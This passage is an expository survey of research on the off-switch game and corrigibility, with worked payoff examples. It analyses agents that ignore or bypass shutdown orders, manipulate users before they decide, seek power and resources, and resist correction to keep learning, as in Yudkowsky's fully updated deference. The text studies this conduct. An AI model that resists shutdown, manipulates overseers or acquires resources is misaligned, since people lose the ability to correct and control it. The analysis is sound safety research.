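In the original game, Alice knows everything relevant that Rob knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) keeps her perfectly rational but gives each player information the other lacks. The players still share a payoff and a prior, and they follow the pair of policies with the highest average payoff.

In their main example, a person wants an assistant to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The assistant has code that is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on 1.0, or modern code, which works only on 2.0. Only the assistant knows which. Not running the code is worth 0, and running it is worth the following.

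| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

Suppose the assistant always waits for her approval. She can't tell which code she is approving. She refuses on version 1.0 because the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0 because it is worth 2 on average. The players earn (−1 + 5)/4 = 1 on average.

They do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and asks her only about modern code. She gives the same answers as before, and for modern code those answers are always right. The players earn (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 7/4, the most they can get. Asking about legacy code would hurt them, because she would refuse it on version 1.0, where it works, and approve it on version 2.0, where it fails.

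So two assistants that are equally unsure about the person's computer behave differently, one acting and the other asking, because they hold different code. (The unknown here is a fact about her computer rather than her tastes, but the mathematics is the same.)

Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal if the assistant's observations add nothing to what the person already knows, even if she doesn't know everything. The original off-switch game is a case of this kind. They also prove that at the other extreme, where the person's observations add nothing to what the assistant knows, it never needs to defer.

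One might then expect an assistant to defer more as the person learns more. In a variant of the example, the person has version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, the code is type A or B, and all six combinations are equally likely.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

If she can see only the first digit of the version number, the assistant does best by always waiting for her approval. She approves only on version 2.0, and the players earn 1. If she can see the whole number, the assistant should run type A without asking and ask only about type B, which she then approves on 1.1 and 2.0. The players earn 4/3, because her better information lets them avoid running type B on version 1.0, the one disastrous combination, while running the code in every other case. This works only if she can infer from a request that the code is type B, so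 the assistant must not ask about type A.

Giving the assistant less information can also reduce deference. Garber and colleagues describe a bug-fixing assistant whose user is equally likely to be a novice or an expert. A novice always benefits from its help. For an expert, help is worth −4 if the code has few bugs, −1 if it has some and 2 if it has many. An assistant that can distinguish all three cases asks the user when there are few or some bugs and acts without asking when there are many. If it can't distinguish "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, because its help in the two merged cases is worth 0.5 on average even to an expert. The average payoff falls from 11/6 to 5/3. Hiding information from a system to make it more deferential could therefore have the opposite effect.

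Letting the two players talk solves the problem only if they can say enough. If the assistant can report everything it sees, always deferring is optimal again, and in the file-deletion game the payoff rises to 2. But Garber and colleagues show that adding a single message to a limited vocabulary can change an assistant that always defers into one that hardly ever does. (In their example the two policies actually tie, though slightly raising one payoff makes rare deference strictly better.)

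These effects also arise when the person decides only on what she sees herself and infers nothing from being asked. More information can also lead such a person to worse decisions, and the assistant may then have an incentive to keep her less informed.

Garber and colleagues argue that an assistant that avoids shutdown only when doing so earns the person more is still a concern, because the payoff function in the model may not capture everything the person cares about. Their examples show that such cases are possible, but not how often they arise in practice. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that a small set of specially designed utility functions guarantees corrigibility in an adapted version of the game, where deference comes from that design rather than from uncertainty alone.

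### An error in the reward function

In the models so far, the agent's beliefs may be incomplete, but they are correct. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) drops this assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the older name for assistance games.) The agent in Carey's model knows that the person's reward depends on a parameter θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and it learns about θ from her instructions. But with probability 0.1, a programming error has put a plus sign where there should be a minus in the agent's formula for the reward, and the agent is unaware that this could happen.

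| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Risky act, true reward 2 − 52θ | 2 | −50 |
| Risky act, faulty reward 2 + 52θ | 2 | 54 |
| Safe act, either formula | 1 | 1 |

Under the faulty formula, the risky act is better than the safe one whatever θ is, so an agent with that formula takes the risky act regardless of its instructions. In the 5 percent of cases where the formula is faulty and θ is 1, the person loses 50, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. No other case earns more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever she does.

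Carey then lets the person order a shutdown after the agent has started on the risky path but before the damage occurs. This does not prevent the damage. The faulty agent ignores the order because shutting down is worth 0 and it believes continuing is worth at least 2.

The result changes if programmers hard-code the agent to obey a shutdown order. The person can tell it to take the safe act and, if it starts on the risky path instead, order it to shut down. A working agent earns her 1 and a faulty one earns her 0, for an average of 0.9.

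The agent in this game starts out evenly split over θ, so it is uncertain about its objective, but it is not uncertain about the formula that contains the sign error. No instruction can reveal the error, because no value of θ makes the risky act look bad under that formula. The off-switch theorem requires the agent to update to the right beliefs about the person's reward, which this agent can't do. A working agent with the same prior over θ can obey an order that this agent disobeys.

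The hard-coded switch is not a complete solution either. If the faulty agent can bypass the point at which the person could shut it down, it does so, and the 50-point loss returns. Carey considers two repairs:

- Paying the agent a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly, so it does nothing useful.
- Paying it whatever it would have expected to earn by continuing works if bypassing the switch costs it even a little, but fails if bypassing brings any small benefit. Carey thinks a benefit is just as realistic, since the agent might find another use for the switch's parts.

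Carey chose the payoffs in this example, and if fewer than about 6 percent of agents had the sign error, the game would be worth playing even without a switch. But that only makes faulty agents rarer, and each of them still ignores the order. Adam Gleave, commenting on later work with Rachel Freedman, makes the fair point that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly. Carey's answer, in effect, is that a shutdown button exists for those cases. He argues that it should work even if there are critical errors in the prior, the reward function or the way the agent classifies its actions. He recommends a small shutdown module whose code engineers could verify, in an agent that has no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it.

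### Repeated rounds and costly questions

*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) relaxes the off-switch game's assumptions that the game lasts one round, that the person is rational and that her feedback is free.

Suppose the game lasts 100 rounds and the agent has two possible acts. It proposes one, and the person tells it to shut off. In a one-round game it would comply, because it has learned that the act is bad for her. But with 99 rounds left, it may still find that she likes the other act. If that act is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10 per round, staying on to ask about it is worth 495 on average, while shutting off is worth 0. So the agent stays on, does nothing for the rest of the round, and proposes the other act in the next.

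Freedman and Gleave fix this by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects a proposal without ordering a shutdown. If she orders a shutdown when she could have said "wait", the agent can infer that it has nothing better to offer and has no reason to stay on.

Human error is harder to fix. A long plan that branches at each answer is more difficult to judge than a single act, so people are likely to make more mistakes as plans grow longer, which gives the agent more reason to disregard what they tell it. Freedman and Gleave suggest that the person approve only plans under which the agent asks before every small step, arguing that she can judge small steps reliably. A commenter on their post doubts this, since a person asked to approve the individual bits a machine sends over the internet would have no idea what those bits would do.

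Asking before every step also means asking many questions, and an agent that cares about the person's utility will skip any that would inconvenience her more than her answer would help. Freedman and Gleave imagine a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion, which would make it safe but practically useless.

A small error rate and a small loss to Alice from being asked can together stop the confident Rob from asking. If Alice errs 1 percent of the time, his gain from asking falls from 0.5 to 0.09. He still prefers to ask, but not if the question lowers her payoff by even a tenth of a unit.

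Freedman and Gleave find some comfort in how their agents fail. The agents mostly pause, wait for more information or choose a cautious action, and are unlikely to carry out the plan the person has just rejected. An agent that doesn't ask about every mug may still shut off when someone tells it to. They suggest that corrigibility may be a matter of degree, and that researchers should try to define a "near-corrigible" range of behavior and find out how safe it is. This hope seems reasonable for agents that skip questions because asking isn't worth it, but it doesn't extend to Carey's faulty agent or to a confident Rob who expects misleading answers, since both would go ahead after a clear "no".

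### When an assistance-game agent does shut down

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask what must be true for an agent to shut down when it should. In their model, the agent first makes a choice that may influence the person. The person then decides whether to request shutdown, and the agent decides whether to comply. Their running example is a chatbot that can manipulate its user before she decides whether to end the conversation.

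They call an agent obedient if it would shut down whenever the person requested it. A person is vigilant if she requests shutdown whenever, on the information she has, she would be better off with the agent off. An agent is cautious if shutting it down would not leave her worse off than a neutral baseline. Caution is meant to stop an agent from making itself so indispensable that even a vigilant person wouldn't turn it off. If the agent is obedient and cautious and ensures that the person stays vigilant, its expected value to her can't be negative.

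An agent can also shut down when it needs to without being obedient, by working out for itself what the person wants. Carey and Everitt prove that an agent in an assistance game will do this if four conditions hold:

- Its observations tell it what the person values.
- Its decision to shut down actually brings about the shutdown.
- The person doesn't request shutdown when it isn't needed.
- Apart from her values, the agent can observe everything on which she bases her request.

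These conditions exclude several of the failures above. The first excludes Carey's faulty agent, which can't learn the person's true values from anything she does. The third rules out the false alarms that lead a confident Rob to ignore Alice, and the fourth rules out the person's private knowledge of her operating system.

An agent can meet all four and still be disobedient. A chatbot could manipulate its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants, work out her real wish and then disobey her request. It would shut down in exactly the right cases, but if she cared about being obeyed, this policy would serve her worse than shutting down. Carey and Everitt prove a further theorem about when an agent that shuts down as needed must also leave the person vigilant and follow her requests. It applies if the agent is cautious, controls its own shutdown, doesn't shut down in every case, and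 is uncertain enough about her values that, whatever it has observed, shutdown might still be what she needs.

The two sets of conditions are hard to satisfy together, because one requires the agent to know what the person values and the other requires it to remain in doubt. The off-switch game satisfies both because Rob is unsure before Alice answers and sure afterwards. An agent that has already learned her values in some other way is no longer unsure. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their assumptions hold only in restricted circumstances.

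In another example, the agent's conduct depends on its prior. A person wants one of three things and reports which. The agent can either leave her alone or manipulate her, which distorts her report and earns the agent a small bonus. An agent that is confident of one of two possible accounts of the distortion manipulates her and uses that account to decode her report. It earns more than 2/3 on average if the account is right and −2/3 if it is wrong. An agent that leaves her alone and does as she asks earns 2/3 under either account. Two agents that are confident of different accounts will therefore interpret the same report in opposite ways, even though both are trying to serve the same person.

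### Whether the agent is right not to defer

One reply to much of this is that if people make mistakes, an agent that serves them well should sometimes overrule them, as the self-driving car should overrule the toddler. The computer scientist Smitha Milli and colleagues have argued along these lines. Neth accepts that Rob is being rational, because given its prior, a "no" from Alice probably has less to do with the hotel than it seems to, and missing a good booking would be a large loss.

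But that defends Rob only if its prior is reasonable. Suppose Rob works for people to whom such hotels are actually worth between −60 and 40, while its prior runs from −10 to 90. If they never make mistakes, Rob asks, they decide, and the average result is 8, the same as with a perfect prior. If they err 2 percent of the time, Rob stops asking and books every time, for an average result of −10. Deferring to them anyway would have averaged about 7.5, so nearly all of the loss comes from Rob's prior.

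Neth replies that this defeats the purpose of the off-switch game. The game was appealing because the machine would defer to people even if designers hadn't written down the right reward function, which is very hard to do. Once people can send misleading signals, deference depends on the machine's prior over what they want, and Neth presumes that this prior is just as hard to get right. The stakes may be much higher than a hotel bill. In an example Neth borrows from Russell, a machine has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the machine is confident that people would approve, and slightly unsure that it would read their answer correctly, it goes ahead without asking.

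Neth argues that such cases would matter even if they were rare, because a single one could be irreversible. Neth adds that nobody has shown they would be rare, and that people often mislead others and themselves about what they want.

Neth is right that the prior matters, but getting it good enough for deference is easier than getting a reward function right. In the hotel example, Rob defers to someone who errs 2 percent of the time as long as its expected loss L is more than 2 percent of G + L. L is 31 percent of that total for a prior from −40 to 60, and about 6 percent for one from −20 to 80, so both pass easily. A designer who has little idea what Alice wants can still give Rob a prior wide enough to keep it asking. A wide prior alone does not prevent an error like Carey's, where every candidate the agent considers is wrong in the same direction. The prior also narrows as the agent learns,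 so one that secures deference on the first day may not do so after a thousand bookings. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* leaves open whether designers could use what they know about people to build priors that inherently favor deferring.

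## Proofs about gathering information and keeping options open

In the off-switch game and its variants, an agent learns what a person wants by asking. But an agent may also expect to be told its objective eventually without asking, and it has to decide what to do until then. Economists worked on this problem well before AI researchers did.

### Preference for flexibility

Someone who books a table for next week chooses a menu now and a dish later. Suppose one restaurant serves only fish, another only steak, and a third both, all at the same prices. A diner who knows she will want fish has no reason to prefer the third restaurant to the first. But if she is equally likely to want either dish, and the one she wants is worth 10 to her and the other 2, then each single-dish restaurant is worth 6 to her on average and the third is worth 10.

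Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied preferences like hers, in which a set of options is at least as good as any part of it and two sets together may be better than either alone. Kreps's theorem reasons in the opposite direction from the example, starting with the preference and arriving at the uncertainty. It needs one further condition: if adding a dish to a menu makes it no better, adding that dish to a longer version of the same menu makes it no better either. Anyone who ranks menus in this way ranks them as if by the formula

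V(A) = Σₛ max U(x, s), taking the maximum over the dishes x on menu A.

Each s is a possible future taste, and U(x, s) is the value of dish x under that taste. So a person who consistently gives something up to keep options open behaves like someone unsure of what she will want.

But her choices do not reveal her prior. The formula multiplies the probability of each taste by how much is at stake under it, so halving a taste's probability and doubling its intensity leaves every ranking the same. *Representing preferences with a unique subjective state space* extends Kreps's analysis to a richer set of choices, which makes the set of possible future tastes essentially unique. It also allows for people who sometimes prefer commitment, such as a dieter who might pick the fish restaurant because it has no steak. Flexibility appeals only to an agent that trusts its later choice, much as Good's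 theorem applies only to an agent that expects to use new information well.

### Irreversible choices

Around the same time, economists reached a related result in conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a natural area when the development can't be undone and its consequences are uncertain. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, restated the argument with two periods. Development in the first period brings a known benefit B. In the second period, development turns out to be either good or bad, and the planner learns which just before that period begins.

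Suppose a dam would be worth 30 in the second period with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Building it now is worth B + 10 on average. A planner who waits can build only if the news is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18 on average. A planner who overlooks the coming news thinks waiting is worth only 10, because she expects to build in the second period regardless.

The difference between 18 and 10 is the *quasi-option value* of leaving the valley alone. Fisher and Hanemann describe it as a tax on development that would correct the second planner's mistake. She builds at once if B is above zero, but should do so only if B is above 8.

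Rob's gain from proposing the booking in the hotel example was also 8. With G for the expected gain and L for the expected loss, as before, Fisher and Hanemann's formula for quasi-option value reduces to min{L, G}, which is also Rob's incentive to defer to an Alice who never errs. Waiting for news before developing a valley is mathematically the same problem as waiting for Alice's answer before booking a room.

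An action can be right even if it is irreversible. If B is 12, the planner should build the dam immediately, even though she could have learned more by waiting. In *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, Traeger (2014) distinguishes two measures that are easy to confuse. Quasi-option value is what learning is worth to someone who has preserved the area. The Dixit–Pindyck option value, from investment theory, is the net value of preserving it. If B is 5, the quasi-option value is 8 and the Dixit–Pindyck option value is 3.

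The OECD says that uncertainty and irreversibility justify this correction only if there is also a chance to learn more. It adds that costs can be irreversible too, since a fishing fleet, for example, is hard to use for anything else. If acting and waiting each rule out some options, the advice to keep options open does not settle which to choose.

The argument also assumes that the information arrives whether or not anyone builds. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, in which only development brings the information. For example, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells off the California coast to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. The prospect of learning then strengthens the case for some development, though a little may be enough if one well would reveal everything. Fisher and Hanemann think independent learning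 often describes environmental questions better, because biologists can study a valley's plants without flooding it.

People may tell an agent what they want, or it may have to try things and watch how they react. In the second case, the agent has a reason to experiment rather than hold back, and agents that start with different hunches may well run different experiments.

### Waiting to hear the objective

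Turner and colleagues bring the economists' problem into AI with what they call a delayed-specification assistance game, the same game from which they derived the averaging result. In this game, a person reveals the whole reward function to the assistant at a random time t. The assistant can see the state of the world but can't affect when the person reveals the function. Once it knows the function, it follows the best policy for it, so the remaining question is how it should act before then.

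Their answer uses POWER, a measure of how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over a distribution of reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s) − R(s)].

The average runs over the possible reward functions R. V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy for R would collect starting from state s, with each step counting γ times as much as the one before. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent can no longer affect the reward for the current step. The factor in front converts the total into a reward per step.

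Suppose an agent stands at a junction where each exit leads to a place it will never leave. Under its prior, the rewards in these places are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With one exit, the agent's POWER is 1/2, the average reward in the only place it can go. With three exits, its POWER is 3/4, the average of the highest of the three rewards. With k exits, it is k/(k + 1), so each further exit adds less than the last.

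Turner and colleagues prove that the expected value of a policy in their game is the sum of two parts:

(1 − γ) · E[R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(sₜ)] + E[γᵗ⁺¹ · POWER(sₜ)].

Here R̄ is the average reward function and sₜ is the assistant's state when the person speaks. The first part is the average reward the assistant collects up to then, and the second is its POWER at that point.

The split follows from what the assistant knows at each stage. Before time t, it has no evidence about the objective, so only the average reward matters, as for any agent that can never learn more. From time t on, it acts optimally for whichever reward function is true. The value of that later stage, calculated in advance, is the average of the best results achievable under each function.

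If the person has a fixed chance p of speaking at each step, the game becomes an ordinary planning problem with a known reward,

R′(s) = (1 − p) · R̄(s) + p · E[V*(s)],

and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ instead of γ. When p is close to zero, the assistant pursues the average reward. As p rises, it gives more weight to being somewhere useful when it learns the objective. Even a small p can matter, because V* adds up rewards over the whole future. If γ is 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100, so a 1 percent chance per step makes future options count about as much as present reward.

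Only POWER matters when every state has the same average reward, or when the assistant cares as much about the distant future as about the present. If every state has the same POWER, only average reward matters.

The theorem gives assistants with quite different priors a common reason to avoid dead ends, but they need not share a policy, because each calculates both parts from its own prior. An assistant that expects a request for coffee or tea will wait near the kitchen, while one that expects to post letters will wait near the door. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that the right prior is hard to specify. They think that existing methods for limiting side effects lead to behavior that depends fairly little on the prior, but they leave this for further theoretical work.

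### A choice between two paths

A smaller example shows how the chance of learning the true objective affects the choice. An agent has three candidate objectives, A, B and C, each with probability 1/3. Each objective assigns 10 to its own outcome and 0 to the other two. Path L yields 4 now, whichever objective is true, but leaves only A's outcome reachable. Path R yields nothing now and leaves all three outcomes reachable. Let q be the probability that the agent learns its objective before the final choice.

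Path L is worth 4 + 10/3, or about 7.3. On path R, the agent gets 10 if it learns the objective and has a one-in-three chance of guessing right if it doesn't, so R is worth

10q + (1 − q) · 10/3.

Path R is better when q · (10 − 10/3) > 4, that is, when q > 0.6. The difference in brackets, about 6.7, is the value of information to an agent on path R. The information has no value on path L, where the agent has only one place left to go.

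The threshold moves if the agent leans toward one objective.

| Probabilities of A, B and C | Value of L | Value of R | Takes R if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 7.3 | 3.3 + 6.7q | q is above 0.6 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 9 | 5 + 5q | q is above 0.8 |
| 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 6.5 | 5 + 5q | q is above 0.3 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 12 | 8 + 2q | never |

If q is 0.9, the first three agents all take path R. If q is 0.5, only the third does, because L closes off the outcome that agent thinks is most likely to be right. The fourth agent takes L even if it is certain to learn the truth, since it is already fairly sure of A and would have to give up 4 to keep the other outcomes open. As with the executors and the locksmith, agents with different leanings act alike when they are likely enough to learn the truth and give up little enough by keeping their options open.

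Even then, the agents may behave alike only until the last step. They will reach the same outcome if they are all waiting to hear from the same person, but they may reach different outcomes if each serves a different person.

### The same average for agents that know their goals

The averaging behind POWER also appears in a debate about agents that have no doubt about their goals. Suppose we replace the one unsure agent with three, one certain of A, one of B and one of C. The agent that wants A takes path L, which gives it 14 rather than 10. The other two take R, which gives each of them 10 rather than 4. An observer who can't tell which agent she is watching should expect it to take R with probability 2/3.

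The final outcome on path R is worth 10 on average to these three agents. The unsure agent also expects 10 there if it is certain to learn, because both figures average the best result for each goal. But the unsure agent may turn out to need any of the three outcomes, so it has a reason to keep them all open, while an agent certain of A has no use for B's outcome. That is why the unsure agent, with its equal probabilities, takes R when q is 1, while one in three of the certain agents takes L.

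Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that, in a range of environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent's options open and avoids deactivation. Turner and co-authors published the theorems behind this claim in 2021, and Thorstad (2026) gives a simplified account of them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*.

The argument compares acts by counting how many ways of reassigning a reward function's rewards among the states make each act optimal. Suppose that one act leads to a region where the agent can do everything it could do after a second act, once one relabels the states, and that the agent can't reach either region in any other way. Then the first act is optimal under at least as many reassignments as the second. In a typical model, an agent that has shut down can only remain in that one state, and many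 other regions offer the same thing and more. In Thorstad's illustration, an agent can enter one of two rooms or shut down, and the theorem ranks the room that allows more movement first and shutdown last.

### What the results about fixed goals establish

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests the broader thesis of instrumental convergence by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, with randomly selected desires. The selection favors no outcome over any other, and how much Sia wants one outcome is independent of how much it wants the others. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is therefore equally likely to prefer either.

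A bias appears when choices come in sequence. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia is offered a different prize each day. It can take the prize, which ends the game, or wait. If Sia plans ahead, it takes the first prize only if it prefers that prize to all the later ones. With five prizes, each equally likely to be its favorite, Sia waits on the first day four times out of five.

Gallow also finds a bias toward acts that leave less to chance and, in many simple decisions, toward keeping one's current desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its current desires and then choose between a and b, or adopt new desires that will make it choose a. Keeping its desires gives it whichever of two outcomes it currently prefers, while changing them gives it only one possible outcome. If the values Sia currently assigns to these three outcomes are drawn independently from the same distribution, it keeps its desires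 two times out of three.

Gallow does not find a general bias toward acquiring resources or staying alive. In another example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Because roulette can lead to further choices and the safe option can't, Sia will probably play. The result assumes that death is no worse, on average, than any other outcome. That is a fair way to represent total ignorance of Sia's desires, but an assistant can know much more about what people want, including that most of them would not want to lose it.

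Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. Tarsney measures power by the set of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a probability distribution over final outcomes. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, an agent with randomly generated goals is more likely to choose the larger set. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. An all-purpose resource such as money or computing power might come close to enlarging the set in this way. Free information never shrinks the set, because an agent can ignore what it learns. Tarsney notes the link to Good's theorem.

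Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Gallow distinguishes what would be useful to have from what is worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people get what they want, but few of them would find it rational to spend their lives trying to earn it. Tarsney's strongest results apply when an agent can take the more powerful position without giving up other options, and Tarsney grants that real choices are rarely like this.

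Tarsney also proves that ranking every pair of positions by power in a way that predicts agents' choices requires knowing more about the distribution of goals. For example, suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome and get each of the others with probability 1/3. In the other, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2 and get each of the others with probability 1/6.

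| | Power to rule out one outcome | Power to favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Agent content with all outcomes but one | 1 | 5/6 |
| Agent content with only one outcome | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The numbers are the agent's chances of getting something it is content with. An agent that is easy to please does better with a veto, and one that is hard to please does better with a way to promote its favorite.

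The same numbers apply to assistants waiting to learn their objective. Suppose one assistant expects people to dislike exactly one outcome, another expects them to like exactly one, and each considers every outcome equally likely to be that one. Both are certain to learn which outcome it is before they use the power they have chosen. Both want to keep their options open, but they choose different powers. "Keep your options open" can therefore mean different policies, even for agents whose priors treat every outcome alike.

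Tarsney thinks the prediction is firmer for an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Such power would tempt most expected utility maximizers unless the downsides of getting it were too great or they already expected to do very well without it. The thesis supports far fewer predictions about agents in a world of many rivals, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things worth having.

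Thorstad considers whether these results support fears that AI will disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe has to establish that agents would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, not just that power would help agents achieve many goals, or even that many agents would pursue it. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank for it, because other things matter too. According to the theorems, agents tend to avoid shutdown, but it doesn't follow that they would sacrifice everyone else to do so.

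Two of Thorstad's objections concern the counting. In the first, designers replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless internal states, such as counting sheep. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can move freely inside. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that going there is optimal under at least as many reassignments of the rewards as entering either room. Either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sensible agent would regard all those states as much the same, in which case counting them does little to predict what it will do.

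The other objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on reassigned versions of them. Thorstad would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. He would rob her if the values of the two acts were swapped, but this does not mean he came close to having the opposite values. Training and moral learning may similarly make some of the counted goals very unlikely.

This second objection is much weaker against an agent that is unsure of its own objective, because the agent's beliefs already include the alternatives, and each gives it a reason to act, weighted by that alternative's probability. Dreamland remains a problem because the agent's behavior depends on what its prior treats as separate things people might want. An assistant would have a reason to go to Dreamland if it took every way of counting sheep to be a serious candidate, but not if it had learned anything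 about people.

### Holding back and taking more

An assistant can keep options open by carrying a vase carefully because someone may want it later, or by buying every vase in town. Turner's dissertation covers both kinds of behavior, and both parts of it use the idea of being able to pursue many possible goals.

Turner proposes attainable utility preservation, a method that rewards an agent for its task and penalizes it for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals. The penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, and it made agents conservative in small simulated worlds. Turner and colleagues show that the solution to the delayed-specification game can be written as average reward minus a penalty for having fewer options than some baseline policy would have left. This penalty becomes a bonus if the agent has more options than the baseline. Uncertainty about the objective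 therefore gives an agent as much reason to gain useful options as to avoid losing them. Agents under attainable utility preservation hold back from gaining more because the designer chose to penalize gains.

Adding a third path to the earlier example shows how one motive can lead to either kind of conduct. On path T, the agent takes resources from other people. This counts as a loss of 4 under all three objectives, but it leaves every outcome reachable and raises the worth of the right one from 10 to 15. With equal probabilities for A, B and C, path T is worth

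−4 + 15q + 5(1 − q) = 1 + 10q.

If q is below 0.6, the agent does best to take the immediate reward on path L. Between 0.6 and 0.7, it holds back and takes R. Above 0.7, it takes the resources. So a better chance of learning the objective first makes the agent patient and then acquisitive, because the resources are worth more to it when it is more likely to know what to do with them.

If taking the resources counts as a loss of 5 or more, T is never better than R. The agent's prior therefore has to include what people think of the taking itself. If its candidate objectives score only the final outcome, the agent counts no loss and prefers T to R at every value of q.

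Whether anyone loses when one agent gains power also depends on the other agents. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each willing to accept any toppings another suggests. Each friend has absolute power over the pizza without taking power from the rest. If people want different things and won't give way, one person gains power over the result at least partly by taking it from the others.

Taking resources can also damage the agent's source of information. Suppose an agent on path R is certain to hear the objective, so R is worth 10, but the people it robs on path T may be unable or unwilling to tell it anything. T is then better only if the agent still has more than a 90 percent chance of learning the objective. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent seeking POWER may stop people from correcting it, or may move too far away for them to reach it easily. Their theorem doesn't cover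 either danger, because in their game the agent can't affect when the person speaks.

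## The argument that an uncertain agent will resist correction

An agent that expects to learn its objective has a reason to keep its options open, and being switched off would remove nearly all of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute concludes that uncertainty about the objective may lead an agent to resist correction. He calls this the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that has learned all it can about its objective has no further reason to defer, and it may foresee this long before it finishes learning.

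### Five policies and a sixth

In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, Yudkowsky imagines an agent with three candidate objectives, each with probability 1/3, which believes that people know the right one. Suppose each objective's best outcome scores 10 on that objective and 0 on the other two. If the agent picks one objective and pursues it, its expected score is about 3.3. If it shuts down and lets people act instead, they achieve an outcome worth 6, because they are less capable than the agent but know what to aim for. Given only these two choices, the agent shuts down, since 6 is more than 3.3.

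In Yudkowsky's story, the agent starts to pursue the first objective and sees its programmers approach the off switch. From this, it infers that the first objective is wrong, which leaves the second and third equally likely. Yudkowsky lists five policies the agent could adopt, then adds the one in the bottom row.

| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Continue with the first objective | 0 |
| Switch to the second | 5 |
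| Switch to the third | 5 |
| Pursue the average of the second and third | 5 |
| Shut down and leave matters to people | 6 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn more, then act | 9 |

Among the first five, shutting down is best, but only because no compromise does well under both remaining objectives. If some outcome were worth 7 under each, the agent would choose that instead. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent knows that people want either paperclips or staples. A universe with half of each would probably score better on average than anything people would plausibly do. A wider range of candidate objectives makes the agent more likely to defer to people, because guesses and compromises both do worse. With a thousand equally likely objectives, a guess is worth 0.01, so the agent would prefer to leave matters to people even if they were barely competent.

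The sixth policy is worth 9 if the agent has a 90 percent chance of ending up with the right objective. More generally, if that chance is r, the policy is worth 10r, and the agent shuts down only if r is below 0.6. Adding candidate objectives doesn't change this unless it makes the right one harder to find.

The agent will also resist only if it thinks resistance is likely enough to work. If a failed attempt would leave an outcome worth 0, it needs to see more than a two-in-three chance of success. So it defers when it can't learn reliably enough or when it thinks it is too unlikely to avoid being shut down. A designer can't rely on the agent's doubt alone to secure deference, and needs at least one of these two conditions to hold as well.

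The off-switch game leaves out the sixth policy, a limitation that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged. The value of information, which gave Rob a reason to ask Alice, here gives the agent a reason to stay on, because learning raises the value of acting for itself from 5 to 9.

Yudkowsky goes further and argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent will behave from the start as if it had a fixed goal, the one its learning would eventually lead to. If people can predict where the learning will end, he reasons, so can the agent. This is right when the endpoint is predictable, but an agent may foresee that it will learn its objective without knowing what that objective will be, and then it still has reason to ask questions and avoid irreversible steps. Such an agent resembles one with a fixed goal only in its attitude to being switched off, but that is enough for Yudkowsky's main point.

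### Making the objective unlearnable

An obvious fix is to build an agent that believes it can't learn any more about its objective. The sixth policy then offers nothing extra, and shutting down is the best option, at 6. Yudkowsky thinks this also removes the agent's reason to defer.

People can achieve 6 whichever objective is right because they do different things in each case. But then the agent can learn which one is right by watching them.

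Suppose instead that people would do the same thing whichever objective is right, so the agent learns nothing about the objective by watching them. They can then achieve a value of 6 only by doing something fairly good under both objectives, and a more capable agent could probably do something similar but better, with a value of perhaps 7. If the right objective has no connection with what people do, the agent has no reason to leave anything to them. Eventually it runs out of evidence and pursues the average of its candidate objectives, like any agent that can never learn more.

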